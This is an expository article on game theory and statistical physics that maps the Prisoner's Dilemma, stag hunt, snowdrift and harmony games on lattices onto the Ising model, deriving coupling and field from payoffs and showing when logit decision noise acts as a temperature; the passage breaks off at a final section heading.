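# Mapping the Prisoner's Dilemma onto the Ising model: payoffs as couplings and fields, strategy noise as temperature

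## The game, the lattice and the Ising model

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Ising model describes magnetism using a grid of small magnets, or spins, that each point up or down, with an energy that depends on how neighbouring spins line up. The game has a similar structure when many players on a grid play against their neighbours, because each player, like each spin, takes one of two states and interacts only with those next to it. If "up" stands for cooperation and "down" for defection, the players' incentives take the form of an Ising energy. Noise in their decisions can then act as a temperature, but only under some decision rules.

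### The game

Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A common choice of numbers is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives the row player these payoffs:

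| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, give the usual minimal definition of rationality, that a rational player does not play a strictly dominated strategy. This is enough to determine the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since neither player has to guess what the other will do. Both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Many authors, including Szabó and Tőke (1998) in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest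 total. The example meets this condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

Two definitions make the conflict precise. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing her own choice alone. A Pareto optimum is an outcome with no alternative that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Galam and Walliser (2010), in *Ising model versus normal form game*, describe the first as a matter of individual interest and the second as a collective point of view. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not a Pareto optimum. (The two lopsided outcomes do count as Pareto optima, because any change would cost the lone defector something.)

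Other orderings of the payoffs give other games. When R > P, we can tell them apart from just the signs of T − R (the gain from defecting against a cooperator) and S − P (the gain from cooperating with a defector).

| Game | T − R | S − P | Example with R = 3, P = 1 | Nash equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | positive | negative | T = 5, S = 0 | both defect |
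| Stag hunt | negative | negative | T = 2, S = 0 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Snowdrift | positive | positive | T = 5, S = 2 | one cooperates and the other defects |
| Harmony | negative | positive | T = 2, S = 2 | both cooperate |

The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a deer only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each should hunt deer if the other does, and rabbits otherwise. In the snowdrift game, also called hawk-dove or chicken, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather leave the shovelling to the other, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In the harmony game, cooperation dominates, so there is no dilemma.

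Only payoff differences affect these choices, and the unit of payoff is arbitrary. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, therefore set P = 0 and R = 1 and draw all four games as regions of a plane with axes T and S. In those units, the running example has T = 2 and S = −0.5.

### Players on a lattice

Each player has a fixed place and a fixed set of z neighbours, where z is two on a chain and four on a square lattice. Modellers usually join the opposite ends or edges so that nobody sits on a border. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, must play the same strategy against all her neighbours, and adds up the z payoffs.

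On a square lattice with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with k cooperating neighbours earns 3k if she cooperates. If she defects, she earns 5k from the cooperators and 4 − k from the defectors, or 4 + 4k in total. Defecting therefore gains her 4 + k, which is always at least 4, so universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then earns 4, compared with 12 under universal cooperation. The dilemma remains on the lattice, but the incentive to defect is now a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of cooperating neighbours.

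In the other games, the lattice can make the outcome much less certain. Szabó and Borsos studied stag hunts on a square lattice, with T = 0.5 and S = −0.6 in units where R = 1 and P = 0, and let randomly chosen players switch strategy only when switching raised their payoff. From a random start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, defection took over. When they started instead with 2 per cent defectors scattered among cooperators, the lattice settled into a different equilibrium, dominated by cooperation. Best responses alone do not determine which equilibrium a large population reaches. Magnets with many possible stable arrangements pose a similar problem, and statistical physics has tools for it.

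### The Ising model

In the Ising model a variable σ, equal to +1 or −1, sits on each site of a lattice. Here +1 will stand for a cooperator and −1 for a defector. (Some authors, including Szabó and Borsos, use the opposite convention, which reverses the sign of the field below.) A configuration is a complete list of the spins, and N sites have 2^N of them, so even a 10 × 10 lattice has about 10^30. Each configuration has an energy

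H = −J Σ σσ′ − h Σ σ

where the first sum runs over all neighbouring pairs, counting each pair once, and the second runs over all sites. The coupling J sets the energy of agreement. When J is positive, a pair of equal spins contributes −J and a pair of opposite spins +J, so agreement lowers the energy. When J is negative, disagreement does. The field h acts on every spin separately, and a negative h lowers the energy of spins at −1.

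Reversing a single spin σ changes the energy by 2σ(h + J Σ σ′), where the sum is now over its z neighbours. The gain from defecting on the lattice has the same form, a constant plus an amount that depends on how many neighbours are in each state. This similarity is the starting point for translating payoffs into J and h.

The configurations with the lowest energy are the ground states. With J positive and no field, there are two: all spins up and all spins down. Any field leaves only one of them as the ground state. With J negative and a weak field, the ground states on the square lattice are the two checkerboards in which every spin is opposite to its neighbours. A field stronger than z|J| aligns all the spins.

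*Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games* compares a ground state with a Nash equilibrium of the whole lattice, but the two are not quite the same. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The closest physical counterpart is a configuration whose energy cannot be lowered by reversing any single spin, and there may be several of these. On a square lattice with J = 1 and h = −1, for instance, reversing one spin in the all-up configuration raises the energy by 6 units, so the configuration is stable against single reversals. But the ground state is the all-down configuration, which has 2 units less energy per spin.

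Thermal agitation keeps a real magnet from resting in its ground state. In equilibrium the system visits every configuration, with a probability given by the Boltzmann distribution:

probability of a configuration ∝ exp(−H/K)

Here K is the temperature in units of energy. Physicists usually write it as T, but in this subject T already means temptation. A configuration whose energy is K higher than another's is less probable by a factor of e, about 2.7.

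A 10 × 10 lattice with positive J and no field shows the effect of temperature. It has one configuration with every spin up and 100 with exactly one spin down. Each of those 100 has four disagreeing pairs, which raise its energy by 8J. At K = J, the 100 configurations together have about 3 per cent of the probability of the all-up configuration. At K = 4J, they have more than thirteen times its probability because there are so many of them, although each is still less likely than the all-up configuration.

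Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over configurations. The Boltzmann distribution minimises the average energy minus K times the entropy, so K sets how much weight entropy has relative to energy. Near K = 0 nearly all the probability is on the ground states, while at very high K all configurations are about equally likely. The usual summary of the system's state is the magnetisation m, the average of the spins. In the game, m is the fraction of cooperators minus the fraction of defectors, so the fraction of cooperators is (1 + m)/2. For example, m = −0.6 means that 20 per cent cooperate.

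Often m changes smoothly with temperature, but at a phase transition in a very large system, a small change in temperature or field alters the collective state abruptly or creates order where there was none. The square lattice with positive J and no field has such a transition at a critical temperature. Up and down spins balance above this temperature, while most spins point the same way below it, even though the energy does not favour either direction. A field removes this transition by favouring one direction, and m then changes smoothly as the temperature rises.

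The chain has no transition at any temperature above zero. Reversing a block of spins raises the energy by 4J however long the block is, because only the pairs at its two ends disagree. Noise therefore breaks up any long stretch of order. On the square lattice, this energy increase grows with the block's perimeter, so large reversed blocks are rare at low temperature.

In a finite system the order is not permanent, but it can last a long time. Szabó and Borsos simulated a snowdrift game on a 10 × 10 lattice, with T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5, P = 0 and K = 0.5. The players stayed near one checkerboard pattern of cooperators and defectors for an average of about 30,000 rounds before switching to the opposite one. In each round, every player had on average one chance to revise her choice. The time between switches grew exponentially with the lattice's side length.

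### From magnets to games

Wilhelm Lenz devised the model in 1920. His student Ernst Ising solved it for a one-dimensional chain in 1925 and found no phase transition. Interest revived when Lars Onsager solved it exactly for the square lattice in 1944 and showed that a transition does occur there. Mullick and Sen (2025) note in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* that the original model assigns energies to configurations but has no rule for how one configuration turns into the next. Roy Glauber supplied a rule in 1963, in which one randomly chosen spin at a time may flip, with a probability that depends on the resulting change in energy. In the long run, the system follows the Boltzmann distribution.

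Social scientists had taken up the analogy by the early 1970s, when Wolfgang Weidlich compared the polarisation of opinion with that of a magnet. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, credit Hans Föllmer with introducing related random-field models into economics in 1974. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, took the decisive step for games by placing players on a lattice and letting them revise their strategies at random moments, with better choices more likely but not certain. Szabó and Borsos credit Blume with showing that, for a suitable class of games, such a rule leads to the Boltzmann distribution.

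Work on cooperation developed partly separately. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice and had every player copy her most successful neighbour. Andreas Herz analysed collective phenomena in such spatial games in 1994. Szabó and Tőke then added noise to the copying, controlled by a parameter K, and remarked that the Ising formalism can handle a game with only two strategies. They meant that the players can be described as two-state variables, which does not by itself make the game behave like an Ising magnet in the long run.

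Galam and Walliser compared the Ising model with game theory for two spins and two players. They found that Ising energies can reproduce every pattern of Nash equilibria in such games, but cannot represent that both prisoners would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Szabó and Borsos later showed how to convert between payoffs and Ising parameters for whole lattices, and reviewed what the physics of the Ising model implies for the corresponding games.

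A magnet has one energy for the whole system, but a game has a payoff function for each player. As Szabó and Fáth point out, each player who moves also changes the payoffs the others face when looking for their own best choice. The first question is therefore which energy, if any, a given set of payoffs defines. The second is which decision rules sample the Boltzmann distribution for that energy, since not every rule does. The rules in the literature differ, with Blume's players weighing their own options and Szabó and Tőke's copying their neighbours.

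## Turning the four payoffs into a coupling and a field

A set of payoffs defines an Ising energy if one pair of values for J and h reproduces every player's incentives, whatever her neighbours do. Such a pair exists for any four payoffs, and finding it takes a few lines of algebra.

Consider a player with n cooperating neighbours out of z. She earns nR + (z − n)S if she cooperates and nT + (z − n)P if she defects. Cooperating instead of defecting therefore changes her payoff by

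n(R − T) + (z − n)(S − P)

In the Ising model, turning a spin from −1 to +1 lowers the energy by 2(h + J Σσ′). With n neighbours at +1 and z − n at −1, the sum Σσ′ equals 2n − z, so the energy falls by

2[J(2n − z) + h]

These two expressions have to agree for every n from 0 to z. Both are straight lines in n, so they agree everywhere if they have the same slope and the same value at n = 0:

- Slope: R − T − S + P = 4J
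- Value at n = 0: z(S − P) = 2h − 2zJ

The slope gives J, and putting that J into the equation for n = 0 gives h:

J = (R + P − T − S)/4

h = z(R + S − T − P)/4

For T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 on the square lattice, J = −1/4 and h = −3. Under these payoffs, defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's payoff by 4 plus the number of her cooperating neighbours. Switching from defection to cooperation therefore changes her payoff by −8 among four cooperators and by −4 among four defectors. The Ising expression gives the same values, 2[(−1/4)(4) − 3] = −8 and 2[(−1/4)(−4) − 3] = −4.

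Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone (2024), in *Asymmetric games on networks*, make the same comparison for networks in which some players have more neighbours than others. The field on each player is proportional to her number of neighbours, but J does not depend on it. They also allow for a reward that depends on a player's own choice and not on how many neighbours she has. Such a bonus for cooperators leaves J unchanged and adds half its value to h. In the example, a bonus of 6 would cancel the field.

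### What the coupling and the field measure

Two payoff differences make the formulas easier to read. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), "greed" means that T exceeds R, and "fear" means that P exceeds S. We can treat both as amounts. Greed, G = T − R, is what a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator. Fear, F = P − S, is what she gives up by cooperating with a defector. In these terms,

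J = (F − G)/4

h = −z(F + G)/4

By cooperating instead of defecting, a player loses F against a defector and G against a cooperator. If F is larger than G, she loses less by cooperating as more of her neighbours cooperate. She then has a reason to match them, and J is positive. If G is larger, she loses more by cooperating as more neighbours cooperate, and J is negative. In the example, G = 2 and F = 1, so J is negative, but a player still gains by defecting against a defector, though less than she would against a cooperator.

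The field h is half of what a player would gain by cooperating instead of defecting if each neighbour chose by tossing a fair coin. Cooperating would then earn (R + S)/2 per neighbour on average, and defecting would earn (T + P)/2. Summed over z neighbours, the difference is 2h. In the example, cooperating earns 1.5 per neighbour and defecting earns 3, so cooperating earns 6 less in total. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used the same comparison to choose between equilibria in games with more than one. They called an equilibrium risk-dominant if its strategy does better against a coin-tossing opponent, and Szabó and Borsos identify the field as the force that favours this equilibrium.

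In a stag hunt, the coupling favours matching a neighbour's choice, while the field can favour defection. Tah (2026), in *Decoherence-controlled collective criticality in a two-dimensional quantum Stag Hunt*, uses a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. The paper goes on to study a quantum version of the game, but its formulas for J and h hold for any symmetric payoffs. On the square lattice, J is 3/4 and h is −1. Cooperating gives the higher average payoff only if a neighbour cooperates with a probability above 2/3, compared with 1/2 if there were no field. The negative field therefore makes cooperation harder to reach, but mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium because a player surrounded by cooperators does best by cooperating. A field removes that equilibrium only if it is stronger than zJ, which is 3 here.

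### Why every Prisoner's Dilemma favours universal defection

In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R and P > S, so greed and fear are both positive and h is negative. J can have either sign, depending on whether greed or fear is larger. Changing the example to T = 4 and S = −1, while keeping R = 3 and P = 1, swaps the values of G and F. The field is still −3, but J becomes +1/4.

The ground state is universal defection in both cases. If the cooperators in any other configuration switch to defection one at a time, each gains by switching, whatever her neighbours are doing, and the energy falls by the amount she gains. Universal defection therefore has a lower energy than every other configuration, whatever the sign of J or the shape of the lattice.

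The formulas lead to the same conclusion. Adding and subtracting them gives h + zJ = −zG/2 and h − zJ = −zF/2. Both are negative in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the field is always stronger than z|J|, the most a player's neighbours can contribute against it. In the example, the field has strength 3 and z|J| is 1. A bonus for cooperating of between 4 and 8 would reduce the field's strength to below 1, and the ground state would become a chequerboard of cooperators and defectors, while a bonus above 8 would make it universal cooperation.

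### The donation game and the weak Prisoner's Dilemma

In the donation game, a cooperator pays c to give the other player b, with b > c > 0. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Greed and fear both equal c, so

J = 0

h = −zc/2

The benefit b has dropped out. A player receives b from each cooperating neighbour whether or not she cooperates herself, so it has no bearing on her choice. Without a coupling, her neighbours' choices do not affect hers either, and the lattice is just a collection of independent spins in a field. Szabó and Borsos note that the literature calls such games "equal-gains-from-switching" or "dummy" games. A lattice of donation games therefore has no collective behaviour if players weigh only their own two options. (If they copy successful neighbours instead, b does matter, because it affects who is successful.)

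The weak Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 1, T = b > 1 and S = P = 0, so greed is b − 1 and fear is zero. The coupling is −(b − 1)/4 and the field is −z(b − 1)/4, so |h| equals z|J|. This puts the game on the border of the region where universal defection is the only ground state.

A cooperator whose neighbours all defect earns 0 and would also earn 0 by defecting, so isolated cooperators add no energy. Only pairs of neighbouring cooperators raise the energy, each by b − 1. Every configuration in which no two cooperators are neighbours is therefore a ground state, including universal defection and a chequerboard in which half the players cooperate.

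Physicists call these configurations hard squares, after a model of particles that cannot sit on adjacent sites. Their number on a large square lattice of N sites grows roughly as 1.503^N, using the constant given in *Emergent Ising degrees of freedom in frustrated two-leg ladder and bilayer s=1/2* (2010). For a 10 × 10 lattice, this gives about 5 × 10^17 ground states. Magnets with negative J also have many ground states when the field is just strong enough to align the spins. The natural logarithm of the number of ground states, divided by N, is then about 0.407 on the square lattice. *Antiferromagnetic Ising model saturation field entropies* (2013) gives 0.394 for the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners in which each site also has four neighbours.

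Many lattice simulations use the weak game because it has only one free parameter. But under an Ising energy, it is a poor substitute for a strict Prisoner's Dilemma at very low noise. Universal defection is the only ground state whenever P − S is positive, however small, whereas in the weak game P − S is exactly zero and an enormous number of other configurations have the same energy as universal defection.

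### The potential

In the derivation, one function, the negative of the Ising energy, tracks every player's incentives. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named such functions potentials and gave a general theory of them. A potential is a function of all the players' choices that, whenever one player switches, changes by the same amount as her own payoff. It need not track changes in the others' payoffs.

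Not every game has one. A potential has a single value for each configuration. If players switch one at a time and eventually return to where they began, the gains of those who moved must therefore add up to zero. Szabó and Borsos cite Monderer and Shapley's proof that it is enough to check loops of four moves, in which two players each switch once and then switch back. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the only loop to check is this one:

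| Move, starting from mutual defection | Mover's gain | With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Row player switches to cooperation | S − P | −1 |
| Column player switches to cooperation | R − T | −2 |
| Row player returns to defection | T − R | +2 |
| Column player returns to defection | P − S | +1 |

The gains cancel for any payoff values because both players face the same payoffs, so every symmetric two-strategy game has a potential. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. One of the players can always gain 2 by turning her coin over. Four such moves return the coins to where they started, but the gains add up to 8, so the game has no potential. Symmetric games with more than two strategies, such as rock-paper-scissors, can also lack a potential.

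The loop also shows how to calculate the potential. Set it to 0 for mutual defection. It is then S − P when one player cooperates and (S − P) + (R − T) when both do. In the example, these values are 0, −1 and −3. In Ising form, the potential of a single link is

Jσσ′ + (h/z)(σ + σ′)

which gives 1.25, 0.25 and −1.75 for the same three cases. These differ from 0, −1 and −3 only by a constant, which affects nobody's choice.

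On a lattice, a player's payoff is the sum of what she earns on her links, so the potential of the whole lattice is the sum of the potentials of all links. Each player has z links, so summing (h/z)(σ + σ′) over all links counts each spin z times and gives a field of h per player.

Galam and Walliser wrote that the Hamiltonian, or total energy, has no counterpart in a game because a game defines no collective utility. The potential is a counterpart, although it does not measure the players' welfare. In the example on the square lattice, universal cooperation gives each player a payoff 8 higher than universal defection does, but the potential per player is 6 lower.

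### What the energy leaves out

There are four payoffs but only two Ising parameters, so the mapping must discard something. To show what it discards, Szabó and Borsos split the payoffs into four parts. With σ for a player's own choice and σ′ for her neighbour's, her payoff from one link is

average + own × σ + other × σ′ + coordination × σσ′

Each coefficient is a sum of the four payoffs with suitable signs, divided by four:

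| Part | Coefficient | With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | In the Ising energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (R + S + T + P)/4 | 2.25 | absent |
| Own choice | (R + S − T − P)/4 | −0.75 | h/z |
| Other's choice | (R + T − S − P)/4 | 1.75 | absent |
| Coordination | (R + P − T − S)/4 | −0.25 | J |

For example, a player who defects against a cooperator has σ = −1 and σ′ = +1. She earns 2.25 + 0.75 + 1.75 + 0.25 = 5, which is T.

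The energy leaves out the average because it is the same in every outcome. It also leaves out the part that depends only on the other player's choice, because that part has the same value whether a player cooperates or defects and so cancels when she compares the two.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the discarded part is large. A player gains 3.5 when a neighbour switches to cooperation, averaged over her own two choices, but loses only 1.5 when she switches to cooperation herself, averaged over the neighbour's two choices. The difference, 2, equals R − P, the amount by which the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeds the payoff for mutual defection.

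Subtracting 3 from everything a player earns against a cooperator changes T from 5 to 2 and R from 3 to 0, while P stays at 1 and S at 0. J and h do not change, since T − R and P − S are the same. But mutual defection now pays each player 1 and mutual cooperation pays nothing, so there is no longer a dilemma. The Ising energy is therefore the same for a game in which everyone would be better off cooperating and for one in which they would not. Galam and Walliser found this gap when they looked at Pareto optima, and filled it by giving each player an extra "altruistic" term for the other's choice.

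### The four games on one map

On the plane of T and S, with R = 1 and P = 0, let T increase to the right and S upwards. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 cross at the point (1, 0) and divide the plane into four quadrants: harmony at the upper left, snowdrift at the upper right, the stag hunt at the lower left and the Prisoner's Dilemma at the lower right. In these units,

J = (1 − T − S)/4

h/z = (1 + S − T)/4

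J is zero along the falling diagonal through (1, 0), positive below it and negative above it. The field is zero along the rising diagonal through the same point, positive above it and negative below it. The Ising parameters are thus another pair of axes for the same plane, rotated by 45 degrees.

Szabó and Borsos divide this plane into three regions according to the ground state on the square lattice. Universal cooperation is the ground state throughout the harmony quadrant and in the half of the stag hunt quadrant above the line h = 0. Universal defection is the ground state throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma quadrant and in the other half of the stag hunt. In the snowdrift quadrant, J is negative and the field is weaker than z|J|, so the ground states are the two chequerboards. The weak Prisoner's Dilemma lies on the line S = 0 to the right of (1, 0), on the border between the universal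 defection and chequerboard regions.

These are the values for some particular games on the square lattice, in their original units:

| Game | T, R, P, S | J | h | Ground state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | −1/4 | −3 | all defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4, 3, 1, −1 | +1/4 | −3 | all defect |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | all defect |
| Weak Prisoner's Dilemma, b = 1.5 | 1.5, 1, 0, 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 | any with no neighbouring cooperators |
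| Stag hunt | 3, 4, 2, 0 | +3/4 | −1 | all defect |
| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | +1/2 | 0 | all cooperate or all defect |
| Snowdrift | 5, 3, 1, 2 | −3/4 | −1 | either chequerboard |
| Harmony | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 0 | +2 | all cooperate |

The parameters also help explain why the stag hunt that Szabó and Borsos simulated, with T = 0.5 and S = −0.6, reached different final states from different starting states. On the square lattice this game has J = 0.275 and h = −0.1. The field favours defection only slightly, while four cooperating neighbours pull a player towards cooperation with a strength of 1.1. A lone defector among cooperators therefore gains by switching to cooperation, even though the ground state is universal defection. With S = −0.5 the field is exactly zero, and the lattice froze into a patchwork of cooperating and defecting areas.

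In the snowdrift quadrant, the field leaves the chequerboard pattern unchanged but affects the boundaries between patches of opposite chequerboards. For a player with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, the coupling terms cancel, so the field alone determines her strategy. With T = 1.3, she defects if S = 0.2, where h is slightly negative, and cooperates if S = 0.4, where h is slightly positive. Szabó and Borsos show frozen patterns for these two games, and the mix of strategies along the boundaries differs accordingly.

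### Reading other authors' formulas

Published versions of this mapping use different conventions, and a few contain slips that change the results.

The simplest difference is that Szabó and Borsos reverse the spin convention, so that +1 means defection. This leaves the coupling derived above unchanged but makes the field h/z = (T − 1 − S)/4, which is positive, and so favors defection, in every Prisoner's Dilemma. A few paragraphs later, however, they say that a negative field drives the players to universal defection. That is correct only if +1 means cooperation, so it is safer to rely on the formula.

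Authors also differ in whether they give the field per link or per player. Tah defines it per link and multiplies it by four in the energy of the square lattice. Tah adds that averaging a player's payoffs over her neighbours, instead of summing them, divides the whole potential by four. This shrinks J and h by the same factor, so it only rescales the noise. Averaged payoffs with K = 0.25 give the same probabilities as summed payoffs with K = 1.

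Forgetting the number of links is a more serious error. In *Emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit*, Sarkar and Benjamin (2018) derive J and h for two players who share a single link, then use the same values on a chain, where each player has two links. The coupling stays the same, but the field should double. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they get h = −3/4, but summing the payoffs over both links gives h = −3/2. Averaging the payoffs instead would not explain the difference, because it would also halve J.

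When they lower P to 0.5, the missing factor changes the ground state. J is then −3/8 and their field is −5/8, which is weaker than z|J| = 3/4. The ground state is therefore a chain of alternating cooperators and defectors, although defection still strictly dominates in the game. With the correct field, −5/4, the ground state is universal defection.

Galam and Walliser also work with a single link. The preprint of their paper contains a misprint in the section that relates the two frameworks. The intermediate quantities they define there lead to a divisor of four in both J and h, but the next line gives J a divisor of two and h none. Both formulas have the correct divisor of four later in the paper.

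The misprint is easy to miss on the square lattice because leaving out the divisor has the same effect on h as multiplying by z = 4. For payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the misprinted formula gives the correct field per player, h = −3, but its coupling, J = −1/2, is twice the correct value. The error shows up when we check the incentives at both extremes. With these values, cooperating instead of defecting would change a player's payoff by −10 among four cooperators and by −2 among four defectors, while the payoffs themselves give −8 and −4.

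## When decision noise acts as a temperature

Take one player on the lattice and hold her neighbours' choices fixed. Let Δ be the payoff she would gain by cooperating instead of defecting, which in Ising terms is 2(h + J Σσ′). Under the logit rule, chance picks one player at a time, and she cooperates with probability

1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K))

and otherwise defects. Physicists call this expression the Fermi function. Her odds of cooperating (the probability that she cooperates divided by the probability that she defects) are exp(Δ/K), so every extra K of payoff multiplies the odds by e.

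| Δ/K | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 |
| −4 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 |
| −1 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.982 |

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 on the square lattice, Δ is −4 for a player with four defecting neighbours and −8 for a player with four cooperating neighbours. At K = 2 she cooperates 11.9 per cent of the time in the first case and 1.8 per cent in the second, so she makes the mistake less often when it loses her more payoff. As K approaches zero, the rule becomes best response. When K is very large, she cooperates about half the time in either case.

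### From the rule to the Boltzmann distribution

If all players follow this rule, the long-run probability of each configuration is proportional to exp(potential/K). This is the Boltzmann distribution at temperature K, because the Ising energy is the negative of the potential. The proof takes four steps.

Let s be a configuration in which a certain player defects, and s′ the same configuration except that she cooperates. On a lattice of N players, she gets the turn with probability 1/N, so the lattice moves from s to s′ with probability (1/N)/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)) and back with probability (1/N)/(1 + exp(Δ/K)). The ratio of the first probability to the second is exp(Δ/K).

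Second, when one player switches, the potential V changes by exactly her own gain, so Δ = V(s′) − V(s). The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore exp([V(s′) − V(s)]/K), which depends only on the two configurations.

Third, suppose that each configuration already has probability π proportional to exp(V/K). Then π(s′)/π(s) equals the same ratio, and therefore

π(s) × probability of s → s′ = π(s′) × probability of s′ → s

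This is detailed balance, which means that each move happens as often as its reversal. Every configuration therefore gains as much probability as it loses at each step, so π does not change.

Fourth, π is the only stationary distribution. When K is above zero, every choice has a positive probability, so the players can get from any configuration to any other in at most N moves. A finite random process with that property has only one stationary distribution. A player may also keep her present strategy, so the process is not periodic and approaches π from any starting point.

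The smallest case is two players with one link between them. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and K = 1, the distribution is:

| Configuration | Potential V | exp(V/K) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 | 1 | 0.560 |
| Only the row player cooperates | −1 | 0.368 | 0.206 |
| Only the column player cooperates | −1 | 0.368 | 0.206 |
| Both cooperate | −3 | 0.050 | 0.028 |

From mutual defection, the row player gets the turn half the time and then cooperates with probability 0.269. That move therefore makes up 0.560 × 0.5 × 0.269, or 7.5 per cent, of all steps. The reverse move makes up 0.206 × 0.5 × 0.731, which is also 7.5 per cent.

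This is Blume's 1993 result. With two strategies, the logit rule is the same as Glauber's rule for spins, since the energy falls by Δ when a spin turns from −1 to +1. Glauber wanted a law of motion for a model whose equilibrium physicists already knew, while Blume started from a model of choice and derived the equilibrium. Konno and Ioannides credit Blume with recognising that the physicists' distribution can be interpreted in terms of logit choices. The underlying idea of random choice predates both papers, and Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces it to Thurstone's work in 1927.

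### What each premise does in the proof

The proof assumes that players move one at a time, that each player evaluates her own alternative strategy, that the game has a potential, and that K is the same for all players.

The first assumption makes Δ the true change in the potential. If two neighbours in the example switch from defection to cooperation together, each expects to lose 1, for a total of 2, but the potential falls by 3. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, Blume (1993) keeps moves separate by giving every player an alarm clock that rings at random moments, independently of the others, so the chance that two clocks ring at the same instant is zero.

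The second assumption connects a player's choice to the potential. It fails for players who imitate, because they compare their own payoff with a neighbour's, and that difference is generally not a change in the potential.

Every symmetric two-strategy game has a potential, so the third assumption always holds here. Matching pennies has no potential. At K = 1, a player who would gain 2 by turning her coin over does so with probability 0.881 when her turn comes, and would then turn it back with probability only 0.119. By symmetry, each of the four configurations has probability 1/4 in the long run, but detailed balance fails because the players step around the cycle in one direction more than seven times as often as in the other.

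The lack of an exact potential matters less at high noise. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) splits a game's incentives into a part that derives from a potential and a remainder that does not. When the noise K is high, the long-run distribution is close to the Boltzmann distribution for the first part, with a relative error that shrinks as 1/K².

A common K is necessary because of the way the steps fit together around a loop. Detailed balance makes the ratio of forward to backward probabilities for each move equal to a ratio of two values of π, so around any closed loop these ratios must multiply to 1. Suppose the row player has noise K₁ and the column player K₂, and let them make the four moves that start and end at mutual defection. The logarithms of the four ratios add up to

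4J(1/K₂ − 1/K₁)

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, K₁ = 1 and K₂ = 2, the sum is 0.5 rather than zero, so detailed balance fails. Detailed balance holds if the two noise levels are equal or if J is zero, as it is in the donation game.

These conditions are hard to meet outside a model. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, conclude that Boltzmann-type equilibria typically do not exist in models of social interaction, because they require agents to be highly homogeneous. Slight evidence suggests that noise levels could equalize on their own. Szabó and Borsos cite simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players copied one another's strategies and values of K, and K became uniform where cooperators and defectors coexisted. But those players imitated one another instead of following Glauber-type rules, and Szabó and Borsos remark only that a similar result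 for those rules would make the thermal picture more relevant.

Unlike detailed balance, a unique long-run distribution requires little more than positive choice probabilities. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) proves that logit players have such a distribution even if they all move at once and each has her own noise level. That distribution need not have the Boltzmann form.

At K = 0, the long-run distribution need not be unique. Suppose a stag hunt on the square lattice starts with a single cooperator among defectors, and one cooperating neighbour is enough to make cooperation the better choice. If the cooperator revises first, she defects and cooperation disappears permanently. If one of her four neighbours revises first, that neighbour cooperates, and the two then sustain each other's cooperation while it spreads to everybody. Cooperation therefore takes over with probability 4/5,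 as Blume shows for best-response players. With any positive K, the players would eventually leave either outcome, and the starting point would not affect the long-run distribution.

Players need not revise equally often. If one player revises twice as often as the others, her moves and their reversals both become twice as frequent, so the ratio between them stays the same. Revision speed does matter if it depends on the strategy. If cooperators revise at γ times the rate of defectors, the ratio of moves from defection to cooperation to moves in the opposite direction gains a factor 1/γ, which has the same effect as adding (K/2) ln(1/γ) to the field. At K = 1, cooperators who revise half as often as defectors add about 0.35 to h. This extra field vanishes as K goes to zero, which agrees with Blume's result in *How Noise Matters* (1994) that such differences in speed do not alter which equilibrium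 a population favours when noise is very small.

### Other rules with the same long run

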